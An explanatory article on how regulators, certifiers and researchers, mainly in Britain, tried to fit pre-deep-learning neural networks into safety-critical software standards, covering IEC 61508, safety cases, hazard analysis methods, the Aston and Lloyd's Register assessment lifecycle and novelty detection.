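# Safety criteria and lifecycles proposed for neural networks before deep learning

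## Neural networks and software safety standards in the 1990s

A neural network is a function built from many simple units, with numerical weights learned from data instead of set by a programmer. Safety-critical software is software whose failure could contribute to death, injury or environmental damage, such as the program that shuts down a reactor. During the 1990s the two began to overlap. In *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis written at Aston University for the certification company Lloyd's Register, Paven (1996) listed networks that helped to control a steel blast furnace and read sleep states from brain recordings, and mentioned pilot studies on naval vessels and car ignition. But anyone who wanted to use a network where it could cause harm had to satisfy standards written with ordinary programs in mind.

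Over the next decade or so, regulators, certifiers and safety engineers, mostly in Britain, tried to work out whether a neural network could meet those standards. They produced a regulator's review, guidelines for assessors, a way of computing a failure probability, a set of safety criteria, a development lifecycle and a network constrained to make it safe. This work came before deep networks, the many-layered kind that has dominated since about 2012, so deep networks are a test of both what they thought was wrong and the solutions they proposed.

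### Units, layers and training

Each unit in a network multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. Suppose a unit in an engine monitor receives a temperature reading scaled to 0.5 and a vibration reading scaled to 0.8, and has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.3. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. A common activation function, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), maps any sum s to a value between 0 and 1, and here gives about 0.62. Changing the vibration weight from −1 to +1 raises the sum to 2.1 and the output to about 0.89, even though the readings and the program code are the same.

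A network arranges such units in layers. The most common type in the applications of the time was the multi-layer perceptron. Its input nodes hold the data, each unit in a "hidden" layer combines the inputs as just described, and each output unit combines the results of the hidden units. In a regression task, where the answer is a quantity (such as a prediction of an engine's state), the output unit usually passes on its weighted sum unchanged. In a classification task, where the answer is a category (such as whether a bearing is faulty), a function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

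The radial basis function network, the other type that most of the early safety work covered, differs in its hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a centre, which is a point in the space of possible inputs, and its output depends only on how far the current input is from that centre. With a bell-shaped function of width 1, the unit gives 1 at the centre, about 0.61 at a distance of 1 and about 0.01 at a distance of 3. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Training is fast because a developer can place the centres by grouping the data into clusters and then solve for the output weights directly. However, the number of hidden units needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Paven also pointed out that when an input is far from all the training data, every hidden unit gives a value near zero, which the rest of the system can treat as a warning. A multi-layer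 perceptron gives no such signal, although it tends to fill gaps in the data more smoothly.

Given enough hidden units, either type can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Training searches for them using a set of examples, each pairing an input with its correct output, called the target. An error function measures the gap between the network's outputs and the targets, often as a sum of squared differences. If the target for the engine monitor above was 1, the first set of weights has a squared error of about 0.14 and the second about 0.01. A training algorithm repeatedly calculates a small change to the weights that would reduce the total error, then applies it. It may stop at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though a much better set of weights exists.

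A network with a low training error can still perform poorly on new data, because real measurements contain noise and a flexible network can fit the noise too, which is called overfitting. In one of Paven's illustrations, a complex model passes through every training point but swings wildly in between. A simpler model fits the training points less well but predicts new points far better. The complex model improves once it has more data. Developers therefore hold back some examples for testing. During training, the training error keeps falling, while the error on the held-back examples falls at first and then rises as the network begins to fit noise.

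Generalisation, how well a trained network performs on inputs outside its training set, is what matters in service. It tends to be good where training examples lie close together and poor where they are sparse. Paven preferred to explain generalisation by data density rather than by the usual distinction between interpolation (between known points) and extrapolation (beyond them), because a prediction midway between two distant examples can be less safe than one just outside their range.

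Paven compared neural network development with ordinary programming, using a marine engine as the example. A programmer would analyse the physics, derive equations and write code to solve them, and could in principle do this without access to an engine. A network developer records data from an existing engine and trains a general-purpose model on it. The same software with different weights could model a distillation column, so everything specific to the engine lies in the weights, which are much harder to interpret than source code. Paven concluded that any assessment of such a system has to be statistical, which assessors at the time were not used to.

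### How engineers justified safety-critical software

Conventional software was already difficult for safety engineering. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, attributed the difficulty to the discontinuity of digital logic. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, so one test covers a range of loads. A program may handle a thousand inputs correctly and fail on the next, and a small change to it can have effects that nobody predicted. The study group held that engineers must assume design faults even in surprisingly small programs.

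In the International Labour Organization's 1998 encyclopaedia of occupational safety, Ron Bell of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguished random hardware failures from systematic failures. Hardware components fail at unpredictable times, so a spare gives real protection. A design fault produces a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same circumstances recur, so a duplicate running the same program fails along with the original. Bell cited an analysis of 34 control-system incidents in which 60% of the failures had been "built in" before the system entered use. He added that no method of quantifying software failure was widely accepted, and that assurance rested instead on procedures for designing, writing and maintaining the code. Safety engineers call evidence that developers followed such procedures process evidence, as distinct from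 product evidence, which concerns how the finished system behaves.

The steps began with requirements. Bell's example of a requirement is that when the temperature reaches a value x, valve y shall open to let water into the vessel. A design then had to meet the requirements, code had to implement the design, and tests had to confirm each stage in turn. Engineers draw these steps as a V, with requirements, architecture and detailed design descending on the left, implementation at the bottom, and integration, testing and delivery rising on the right.

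A second set of activities, the safety lifecycle, ran alongside. Its subject was hazards, meaning states of a system that could lead to harm. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, described the stages in detail, and in 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, listed much the same sequence as the background to their own proposal for networks:

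- Preliminary hazard identification draws up the list of hazards. In practice engineers mostly worked from checklists of what had gone wrong before in the same kind of system.
- Functional hazard analysis, with risk analysis, judges how severe and how likely the resulting accidents would be, often in broad bands running from "negligible" to "catastrophic" and from "incredible" to "frequent". Many of the initial safety requirements come from here.
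- Preliminary system safety assessment takes place while the design is still incomplete. Analysts work backwards from each hazard to its possible causes, check that the proposed design could meet the safety requirements, and refine those requirements. Pumfrey considered it one of the weaker phases in many companies.
- System safety analysis, the final assessment, examines the completed design and gathers the evidence that it meets the requirements.

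Pumfrey's running example was an automatic gearbox that selects gears using a speed signal from a toothed wheel and a sensor. An analyst asks what would happen if the signal were missing or wrong, and traces "no speed data" back through the sensor, the wiring and the signal processing. The answers can change the design. For instance, the system can treat a speed reading of zero as a fault if the engine is running fast under heavy load. Every step relies on the analyst knowing what each part does.

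Three standards recur in the work on neural networks. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), replaced a 1991 interim version. It covered the software in British military equipment, but not the safety of the whole system. ARP 4761, published in 1996 by the American engineering society SAE, gives guidelines for assessing the safety of civil aircraft systems. IEC 61508, which circulated for much of the decade as the draft IEC 1508, is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry.

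IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts only when something calls on it, such as an emergency shutdown, each level corresponds to a range for the probability that it fails when needed:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
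| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

For functions in continuous use the standard sets a rate of dangerous failures per hour instead.

It is hard to support the upper rows by testing alone. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it handles n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. To claim even the lenient end of SIL 4 with 95% confidence, a tester would need some 30,000 consecutive demands without a failure, all typical of real service. Littlewood and colleagues called the reliability that anyone could demonstrate for software "quite modest" and advised against safety cases that depend on more. For software, a SIL therefore served mainly as a guide to which development methods to use. The standard's tables grade techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" at each level, and at levels above SIL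 1 they discourage using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

The evidence from all these activities went into a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kurd and Kelly quoted the definition in Defence Standard 00-55, which calls for "a well-organised and reasoned justification based on objective evidence". The standard also distinguished between arguments based on testing and analytical arguments, which rest on examining the software itself. Kurd and Kelly thought analytical arguments were harder to produce, largely because developers must show that they have found and dealt with every hazard.

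A safety case in prose can run to hundreds of pages, and a gap in the reasoning is easy to miss. Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, lays out the argument as a diagram. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle is a goal, or claim. A parallelogram is a strategy, which explains how the claims beneath it support the one above. A circle is a solution, a reference to evidence such as a test report. Boxes with rounded ends give context, and ovals marked A or J hold assumptions and justifications.

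The diagram reads from the top down. Suppose the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe. An arrow with a solid head, meaning "is supported by", leads to the strategy of arguing that the designers have eliminated each hazard. An arrow with a hollow head, meaning "in the context of", links that strategy to the assumption that they have identified all credible hazards. One goal per hazard sits below the strategy, and a circle below each goal cites the analysis that supports it. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the goal still lacks a supporting argument.

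At each branch, the author asserts that the lower claims together establish the upper one. A reviewer can dispute that assertion, the assumption, or the evidence shown in a circle. The diagram makes an argument easier to challenge but does not make it true, as the working group stresses.

### Morgan and Austin's diagnosis

Complaints that neural networks fitted badly into this scheme go back at least to Johnson, Hallam and Picton (1990), who objected in *Safety critical neural computing* that conventional networks cannot explain their output. Morgan and Austin (1995), of the University of York, gave a broader diagnosis in *Safety critical neural networks*, which they presented at a neural network conference in Cambridge. They started from the premise that engineers had no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems.

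Morgan and Austin began with the safety engineer's need for a "rigid" specification, meaning one "not open to misinterpretation". For conventional software, industry relied on well-established informal methods, while researchers favoured formal methods, which state the required behaviour in mathematics so that one can prove that a program conforms to it. The 1991 version of Defence Standard 00-55 called for formal specification and proof. The builders of SHOLIS, a shipboard system that advises crews on helicopter operations, were the first to attempt to meet all of its requirements. Morgan and Austin found no similar methods, formal or informal, for specifying neural networks.

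They next argued that neural networks are hard to decompose. Engineers cope with a complex design by splitting it into components, and those into smaller ones, until each is simple enough to analyse. A network embedded in a larger system can count as one component, but it does not divide readily into useful subcomponents, and methods for designing networks hierarchically were not advanced enough to help. The network may therefore stay highly complex and hard to analyse however carefully engineers have divided the system around it.

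Morgan and Austin saw another obstacle in the problems people choose networks to solve, whose solutions tend to be hard to describe formally. Bell's valve requirement fits in one sentence, but there is no comparable sentence defining which patterns of ink count as a handwritten 7. They therefore thought existing verification methods were unlikely to succeed and suggested that more complete testing might have to replace them. They were less worried about the implementation. Standard methods can make it reliable when an ordinary computer emulates the network, and suitable architectures, hardware and training techniques could add protection at the level of the computation itself.

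Despite these difficulties, they found it "tempting to believe" that if someone did devise a rigid way to specify a network, proving that the network conformed should be relatively easy compared with doing the same for software. Their reasons were that appropriate statistical methods were available and that a network is simpler than a program. The networks of the time were simple in one sense, because a trained multi-layer perceptron performs a small, fixed number of multiplications, additions and activations, the same for every input. Whether that simplicity makes proof easy became a practical question only when researchers built proof tools for deep networks.

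## The Health and Safety Executive's review of 2001

According to Brazendale (1995), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), where Bell worked, began advising industry on computers with a 1981 booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*. The booklet covered how safety practice would have to change for computer-controlled machinery. Fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems followed in 1987. Process plants had relied for protection on mechanical devices, such as relief valves, and on electrical relays, which could, for example, stop a storage tank from overfilling. By 1995 computers were taking over burner management, emergency shutdown, and fire and gas systems.

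In 2001 HSE published *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*, by Paulo Lisboa, as Contract Research Report 327/2001. Two years later, Kurd and Kelly described it as an extensive review of many areas in which industry used networks for safety-related work, with medical systems, industrial process control and defence as typical examples. They wrote that networks in these areas had only advisory roles, in which a person or another system makes the final safety-relevant decision, because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for giving them a greater role. This may have slightly oversimplified the situation, since Paven had already listed networks that helped to control a blast furnace, and the boundary between advising and helping to control is not obvious.

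At least one other safety body was interested in neural networks. Kosiński and Kozłowski's *Artificial Neural Networks* (1998) had already presented them to occupational safety specialists as "modern systems for safety control". But in many industries, a network that did more than advise would have to satisfy IEC 61508, which people have interpreted in very different ways.

### What IEC 61508 said about artificial intelligence

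The tables that grade techniques by SIL are in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which deals with software, and Part 7 describes the techniques. The table for software architecture in a late draft of Part 3, by the IEC (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission, includes these rows:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bag | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
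| Artificial intelligence fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Formal methods | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

"No recommendation" meant that a technique was neither encouraged nor discouraged. "Not recommended" was a definite warning against a technique, but developers could still use it if they explained why during safety planning and agreed the reasons with the assessor. Developers who left out a "highly recommended" technique had to do the same.

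Kurd and Kelly's group at York later read the standard as allowing neural networks to serve as safety bags and as limiting them to SIL 1 in safety-critical systems. The descriptions in Part 7 do not support this reading. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009) reproduces the 2000 text, in which the two techniques have separate entries and different purposes.

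A safety bag is an external monitor that runs on its own computer and follows its own specification. It ensures only that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the main computer approaches a hazardous state, either the bag or the main computer must bring the system back to a safe one. For a program that controls the heating of a vessel, the bag's specification need not include the best temperature for the process, only the temperature above which the vessel becomes dangerous. The entry does not mention neural networks, and it requires the bag's own hardware and software to qualify at the appropriate SIL. The draft table recommends safety bags from SIL 2 upwards, so the technique is not confined to SIL 1.

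Artificial intelligence fault correction lets a system respond to its own faults while running. According to its entry, AI-based systems could help to forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, and could do so efficiently because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". That describes a rule-based program, or expert system, of the kind common in the 1980s, and the two works cited in the entry concern automatic programming and expert systems. A neural network has no such written rules, so the claimed advantage would not apply to it. The entry also refers readers to a general warning that safety-related systems should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to repair it.

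The York reading seems to have combined the two entries, taking the role from one and the SIL 1 limit from the other. This may be because the only reference under "safety bag" is the conference paper *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

The standard rated one technique, the use of AI to correct faults, and discouraged it above SIL 1. It did not ban neural networks, and the rating would not apply to a network that recognised pedestrians or estimated a pressure, because neither task involves correcting faults. *AI at work* (2021) reported that the 2010 edition still neither recommended nor advised against the technique at SIL 1, and that the standard did not consider learning systems.

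The draft's silence did not make neural networks easy to approve. The draft highly recommended structured programming and a modular approach at every level, and required developers to check code against its design. The program that runs a trained network is short and conventional, so it could pass all these checks, but they would not test the weights. The draft also required developers to verify "application data", including the "correctness of the data values". Its example was a parts program, the list of instructions for a computer-controlled machine tool, which an engineer can compare with a drawing of the part. Weights are arguably application data too, but there is no drawing to compare them with. An engineer can judge whether −1 is the correct vibration weight in an engine monitor only by seeing how the whole network performs.

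Part 7 also allowed developers to trust an existing component on its service record, without reanalysing its design, if it had an unchanged specification, at least a year of service in different applications, a known pattern of demands and no safety-related failures. It required 300 operational runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and 690,000 to show one below 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence. This approach suits a neural network in one respect, because it does not depend on understanding how the network works internally. But under Part 7 a service record is enough by itself only in rare cases, and retraining the network would presumably restart the count.

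More recent papers disagree about how IEC 61508 treats AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) groups it with standards that "practically forbid the use of AI". *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, treats AI as something the standard leaves out. It suggests adding tables of AI-specific measures for each SIL, provided that they are as effective as the existing measures for ordinary software, but doubts that anyone could support such claims of effectiveness in practice. The underlying difficulty, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), is that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so rigorous design methods give much less assurance about its behaviour. "Practically forbid" therefore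 fairly describes the standard's effect at higher SILs, though not its text.

### HSE's survey of AI use in 2024

HSE later surveyed the use of AI in the industries it regulates. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) combined examples from HSE staff with responses to an anonymous online questionnaire, distributed mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024. They received 294 entries and removed 47 that were invalid, duplicates or wishes for the future, leaving 247 use cases in 14 sectors, 150 of them from the questionnaire. The most use cases came from logistics and transport, construction, and manufacturing.

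Respondents described their systems in free text, and the researchers used a neural network to sort the answers into categories. A language model converted each description and a short definition of each category into lists of numbers. The program then assigned each description to the category whose numbers were most similar to its own, or to "other" if no similarity reached 0.3. In a check of 100 descriptions, this method was right 84% of the time for the broad categories and 87% for a more detailed set.

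| Broad category | Share of use cases |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% |
| Occupational monitoring | 16.2% |
| Maintenance | 3.6% |
| Other | 33.2% |

The share for maintenance is almost certainly too low. In the detailed classification, predictive maintenance accounts for 3.6% of cases and drone inspection, which the researchers describe as a maintenance use, for another 6.1%. Many such cases probably ended up under "other". Chambers and colleagues found that most errors came from descriptions that covered several uses and so matched no single category well.

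The most common detailed use was writing health and safety documents, at 25.1%. Companies used large language models to draft risk assessments, procedures and forms for handling hazardous substances. One respondent said GPT-4 produced safety documents with over 90% accuracy. This respondent listed no assurance measures, and relied on managers to review the output and on keeping it away from high-risk operations. Computer vision, mostly for spotting missing protective equipment or people in forbidden areas, made up 10.1%, and driver monitoring made up 9.3%.

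Under "control of plant or equipment", the researchers listed driverless forklifts in warehouses, vehicles in quarries, and software that sets fill limits for a process vessel. Another system stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry from operating when a worker is in the danger zone. Here AI performs a safety function directly instead of advising a person who does.

The 2001 review can be compared only roughly with the newer survey, since Lisboa covered safety-related neural networks and the survey covered any AI used for safety, productivity or quality. Industrial control features in both. Medicine and defence, two of the three areas that Kurd and Kelly mentioned, are not among the sectors in the 2025 classification. The clearest addition is writing documents such as risk assessments, which the networks of 2001 could not do. The systems' authority also changed. In Kurd and Kelly's account, networks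 only advised, whereas about a fifth of the 2025 cases involved controlling equipment or analysing data from it. These systems did not necessarily have the final say, as many respondents required human approval for high-risk decisions or kept a separate safety system without AI.

The survey cannot show how many of these systems were safety-critical, because none of its seven questions covered SILs or the consequences of a failure. The respondents chose to take part, and Chambers and colleagues warned that the results are not statistically representative and that some may already be out of date. Respondents could not name the type of AI in 23.5% of the computer vision cases, and the researchers suspected that many buyers of ready-made camera systems did not realise that these contained neural networks. Such buyers are unlikely to have assessed the network separately.

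Respondents worried about workers trusting AI too much and losing their own skills, about systems failing to recognise hazards, and about how systems would behave outside the conditions covered in training. Besides human review, they reported testing before use, continuous monitoring, automatic shutdown and third-party audits. Some cited ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. Chambers and colleagues thought the reliance on human oversight was prudent, but that more critical autonomous systems would need assurance methods beyond this.

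### Adapting hazard analysis to AI

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) proposes extending four methods that industrial engineers already use. HSE funded the work, but it does not necessarily reflect HSE policy. The worked example is a small driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory and uses cameras and LiDAR (laser ranging) to avoid people and obstacles. A "black-box" AI makes every steering and speed decision.

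The first method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team goes through a design and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to ask what would happen if each quantity departed from its intended value. Chambers added words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift" (performance worsening as conditions change). For example, applying "misinterpretation" to the sensor input identifies the hazard that a vehicle could mistake a reflective floor for open space and hit someone. The worksheet lists glare and poor sensor calibration as possible causes, and checking sensor data in real time as a recommended action.

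Analysts then use failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) to rank the ways each component can fail. They score each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores. In the example, a vision system that misinterprets an unfamiliar scene scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. A deliberate attack on the sensors is more severe but much rarer, and scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. Contaminated training data scores 216, largely because it is hard to detect.

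A fault tree works backwards from an accident, here a collision, to combinations of causes. "Insufficient or biased training data" appears in two places in the tree for the vehicle, so one flaw in the data could contribute to the accident by two routes.

These methods partly address Morgan and Austin's complaint that networks are hard to decompose, since they let engineers look for hazards without dividing up the network. But the causes they find are general. An analyst can trace a missing speed signal to a particular wire, as in Pumfrey's gearbox, whereas "insufficient diversity in training data" does not identify which obstacles the vehicle will miss.

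Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) puts numbers on the safeguards. It starts with how often a dangerous event begins and multiplies by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. In one of Chambers's scenarios, drift causes a navigation error once every ten years, and there are four layers between the error and a collision:

| Layer | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
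| AI anomaly detection that stops the vehicle | 0.1 |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 |
| Separate LiDAR-based collision avoidance | 0.01 |
| Hard-wired emergency stop button | 0.1 |

The expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one collision in a million years, which is a tenth of the target frequency of one in 100,000 years.

This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and Chambers warned that with AI this "cannot be assumed". The anomaly detector may share the navigation system's blind spots if both learned from similar data. If it always failed along with the navigation system, the frequency would rise to once in 100,000 years, which is the target. The remote override and the emergency stop both need an operator to notice the problem. If they also failed together, the frequency would rise to once in 10,000 years, ten times the target.

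The figures for the individual layers also need support. The example treats the LiDAR system as a "diverse AI system" that fails once in 100 demands, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 demands without a failure, by the arithmetic in Part 7. The result would hold only while conditions in the factory stayed the same. Chambers recommended detecting drift and setting triggers for retraining, but cautioned that periodic or triggered reassessments can still miss some risks that change over time.

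## The Aston and Lloyd's Register assessment guidelines

Supporting a figure such as one failure in 100 demands requires evidence, so if a neural network does the work, someone has to assess the network. Lloyd's Register wanted to offer that service in the mid-1990s. It had provided certification since 1760, mainly for ships, and by then it also had clients in the chemical, oil, transport and software industries. Paven acknowledged a commercial motive, since neural networks were a possible new market and the first company to assess them would have an advantage over its competitors. But if a system failed under conditions that its certificate covered, Lloyd's Register could lose credibility and face legal liability. Its assessors' usual methods also assumed an algorithm and a rigorous specification, which trained networks lacked.

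Lloyd's Register turned to researchers in Aston University's Neural Computing Research Group. The group's project page, *Validation and Verification of Neural Network Systems*, listed AEA Technology, British Aerospace and the research council EPSRC as the other backers of the three-year project. Paven's thesis came out of the first year. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) then described the method and two trials of it. The guidelines were for software assessors with no background in neural networks, and they set out principles rather than particular techniques. Their text remained confidential, but Paven's thesis contains the good practice rules they were based on.

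The project covered only feed-forward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back, trained for regression or classification. The group roughly estimated that these made up 70 to 80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control, the industries with most of the safety-critical uses.

The project left recurrent networks, which contain loops, for later because too many questions about validating them were still open. It also postponed work on neural controllers, which issue commands to a machine instead of predicting its state. Only in special cases could mathematicians prove that such a controller would keep a system stable, and Paven noted that most live applications put the network inside a conventional controller anyway. The project also excluded non-stationary data, which come from a system that changes over time, such as an engine that wears.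 A network for such a system may have to keep learning after installation, and nobody knew how to assess that. The exclusions were reasonable for a first attempt, but they removed the networks with the most direct control over machinery and those that would change after certification.

### Training as compilation

Deriving equations and fitting a model to data are less distinct in practice than in Paven's marine engine example. Engineers nearly always need some real data to calibrate their equations, and a network application usually includes ordinary code that prepares the inputs.

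Nabney and colleagues compared the training software to a compiler, which translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. In this analogy, training corresponds to compilation and the weights to machine code. Source code has no exact counterpart, but the training data come closest. Nabney and colleagues regarded the data as part of the "program" and wanted developers to control them as strictly as other project documents.

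Nabney and colleagues expected the software that trains and runs a network to be fairly straightforward to certify by existing methods, since it is much smaller than a real compiler. The developers of one application the group assessed wrote about 700 lines of neural network code. Paven also described a direct check on the hardest part, the calculation of how the error changes with each weight. A tester can very slightly increase and decrease a weight, measure the error each time, and compare the difference with the program's answer.

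The analogy with a compiler is limited because a training program can be correct and still produce a bad network, whereas a correct compiler produces machine code that does what the source code specifies. Training may stop at a poor local minimum or fit the noise in the data, and the examples do not determine the correct output for inputs that fall between them. Paven accepted that correct algorithms and well-prepared data did not guarantee the required accuracy, so the assessor had to judge the data and the trained network separately.

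### The six-stage lifecycle

Nabney and colleagues set out six stages: problem definition, data collection, preliminary data analysis, model development, integration, and operation and maintenance. Paven's version had a seventh, model validation, between model development and integration. Developers were expected to return to earlier stages repeatedly, since they could not predict a network's accuracy before training it. At each stage the assessor looked for both process and product evidence, because the group thought neither was sufficient alone.

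Problem definition cannot produce a full functional specification, because nobody knows in advance the exact function the network should compute. Paven wanted a plain-language aim with a measurable limit, such as recognising handwritten characters with an error probability of at most 1%. The specification should also give the range of each input, identify any values that could make the equipment unsafe, and state the SIL of any safety function. It can set stricter accuracy limits where errors matter more. In one of Paven's examples, the error bars (intervals around the output that should contain the true value with a stated probability) must stay within 1% of the predicted value above 100°C, and within 5% elsewhere. This partly provides the specification method that Morgan and Austin could not find. But Paven admitted that it was hard to work out how narrow the error bars need to be from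 the ways a machine can fail.

For data collection, the assessor asks where the data came from, whether the measurement method changed during collection, and whether the conditions matched those in which the network will operate. The data should include every relevant type of failure. Developers also collect prior knowledge, such as physical limits on a variable, which they can build into the model or use to check it. Data work as a whole could take up to 40% of development time.

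In preliminary data analysis, developers check the data they have collected for problems that could mislead them or the network. If a sensor gives no reading above a certain temperature, deleting the incomplete records would delete all the hottest cases. An extreme value may be a measurement error, which developers should remove, or a rare fault, which the network needs to learn. Some problems also have two correct answers. If valve positions of 20% and 80% both produce the same flow, a network trained to predict the position from the flow will tend to predict 50%, which is wrong.

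Developers then divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between models, and a test set that they leave alone until the end. Paven stressed that the test set should contain different conditions in the same proportions as real service. Suppose a network is wrong in 10% of cases during start-up and 2% at other times. If start-up makes up a tenth of the test set, the measured error is 2.8%, but if it makes up half of real service, the true error is 6%. Paven corrected for this by weighting each test case by how common such cases are in service relative to the test set.

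During model development, the assessor checks that the developers tried a simple linear model first, since a network may be unnecessary. The developers should train several networks from different random starting weights, to reduce the risk of a poor local minimum, and record the random seeds so that others can reproduce the results. Paven also cited a rule of thumb that the training set for a two-class problem should have at least as many examples as the number of weights divided by the tolerated error rate. A network with 100 weights and a tolerated error of 1% would need at least 10,000 examples, more than most projects had at the time.

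Paven also recommended combining different networks by majority vote. In an experiment by Partridge and Yates, 15 multi-layer perceptrons had an average accuracy of 97.90%, and their majority vote was 98.48% accurate. Replacing the best five with radial basis function networks lowered the average to 95.08% but raised the vote's accuracy to 98.51%, because the new members made different mistakes. Paven thought such gains mattered where a specification demanded very high accuracy, though this one only reduced the errors from 152 to 149 in every 10,000 cases.

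Validation tests the finished model against the specification and checks the model's assumptions. For example, error bars that extend two standard deviations either side of the prediction should contain about 95% of the true values. Integration is closer to ordinary software testing. The assessor checks that developers have tested the input preparation, the network and the output processing separately, and then the connections between them.

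The operation and maintenance stage exists because a network can become unreliable without any change to its weights. Paven wanted operators to monitor the inputs and the errors, inspect equipment for wear, and analyse the effects of replacing any part that supplies data to the network. Paven also wanted anyone installing a copy elsewhere to check first that the new environment matches the old one and, if in doubt, to retrain and retest the network.

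### Bishop's novelty detection

Nabney and colleagues recommended novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, for every safety-critical network. They cited Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which describes such inputs as an important potential source of error once a network is in routine use. Bishop studied how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output, and demonstrated a way of measuring novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

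The procedure begins by estimating the density of the training inputs, meaning how closely they are packed around any given point. One simple method places a bell curve over each training input and takes the average height of the curves. For a single input variable x, N training inputs c₁ to c_N and curves of width w, the density is

p(x) = (1/N) × Σ [1/(w√(2π))] × e^(−(x − cᵢ)²/(2w²)).

The developer next chooses a threshold. In operation, the system calculates the density at each new input and flags the input if the result is below the threshold. Suppose there are only two training inputs, at 4 and 16, the width is 3 and the threshold is 0.03:

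| New input | Density | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.063 | No |
| 10 | 0.018 | Yes |
| 25 | 0.0007 | Yes |

Unlike a simple range check, the system flags the input at 10, midway between the examples, and accepts the one at 3, just outside their range.

Density is a guide to reliability because training minimises the total error, and regions with many examples contribute most to that total. Paven reported that, in regression, the width of the error bars is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. Researchers had proved this for a class of models that includes radial basis function networks, but had only observed it in experiments with multi-layer perceptrons.

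Setting the threshold takes judgement, because the system will reject ordinary inputs if it is too high and accept some that it should reject if it is too low. The density is also hard to estimate when there are many input variables. Dividing each of 10 variables into 10 intervals gives 10 billion cells, while Paven put the typical number of training examples below 10,000. The problem is far worse for deep networks that take whole images as input. Unlike a prediction, a density estimate also can't be checked against a correct answer.

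Even a perfect density estimate would miss some changes. For example, as an engine wears, the correct output for familiar sensor readings may change. Nabney and colleagues therefore wanted operators to also check the accuracy of the outputs, which is possible only if the true values eventually become available.

### The two trial assessments

The group tested the guidelines on two real projects, with software assessors from Lloyd's Register taking part. The first was Questar, a sleep monitor developed by Oxford University with Oxford Instruments and already used by clinicians as a diagnostic aid. It analysed EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. An expert working by hand assigned a sleep stage to every 30 seconds of recording and took about an hour to score a whole night. Questar scored every second and finished the night in 10 seconds.

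Questar's software summarised each second of the signal as a few numbers, from which a network estimated the probabilities of wakefulness, REM sleep and deep sleep. Nabney and colleagues wrote that the network was a radial basis function network. According to Paven's more detailed report, the developers had rejected that type as too slow and used two multi-layer perceptrons, one for clean signals and one for signals disturbed by muscle activity, and a third network to choose between them.

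The assessors praised the testing, which included clinical trials and a comparison with experts' results on 7,200 samples. They were less satisfied with the specification. The developers had written it early but set performance targets only at the end of the project. The main developer told the assessors that the team had not used the specification much. The developers had also never asked clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be.

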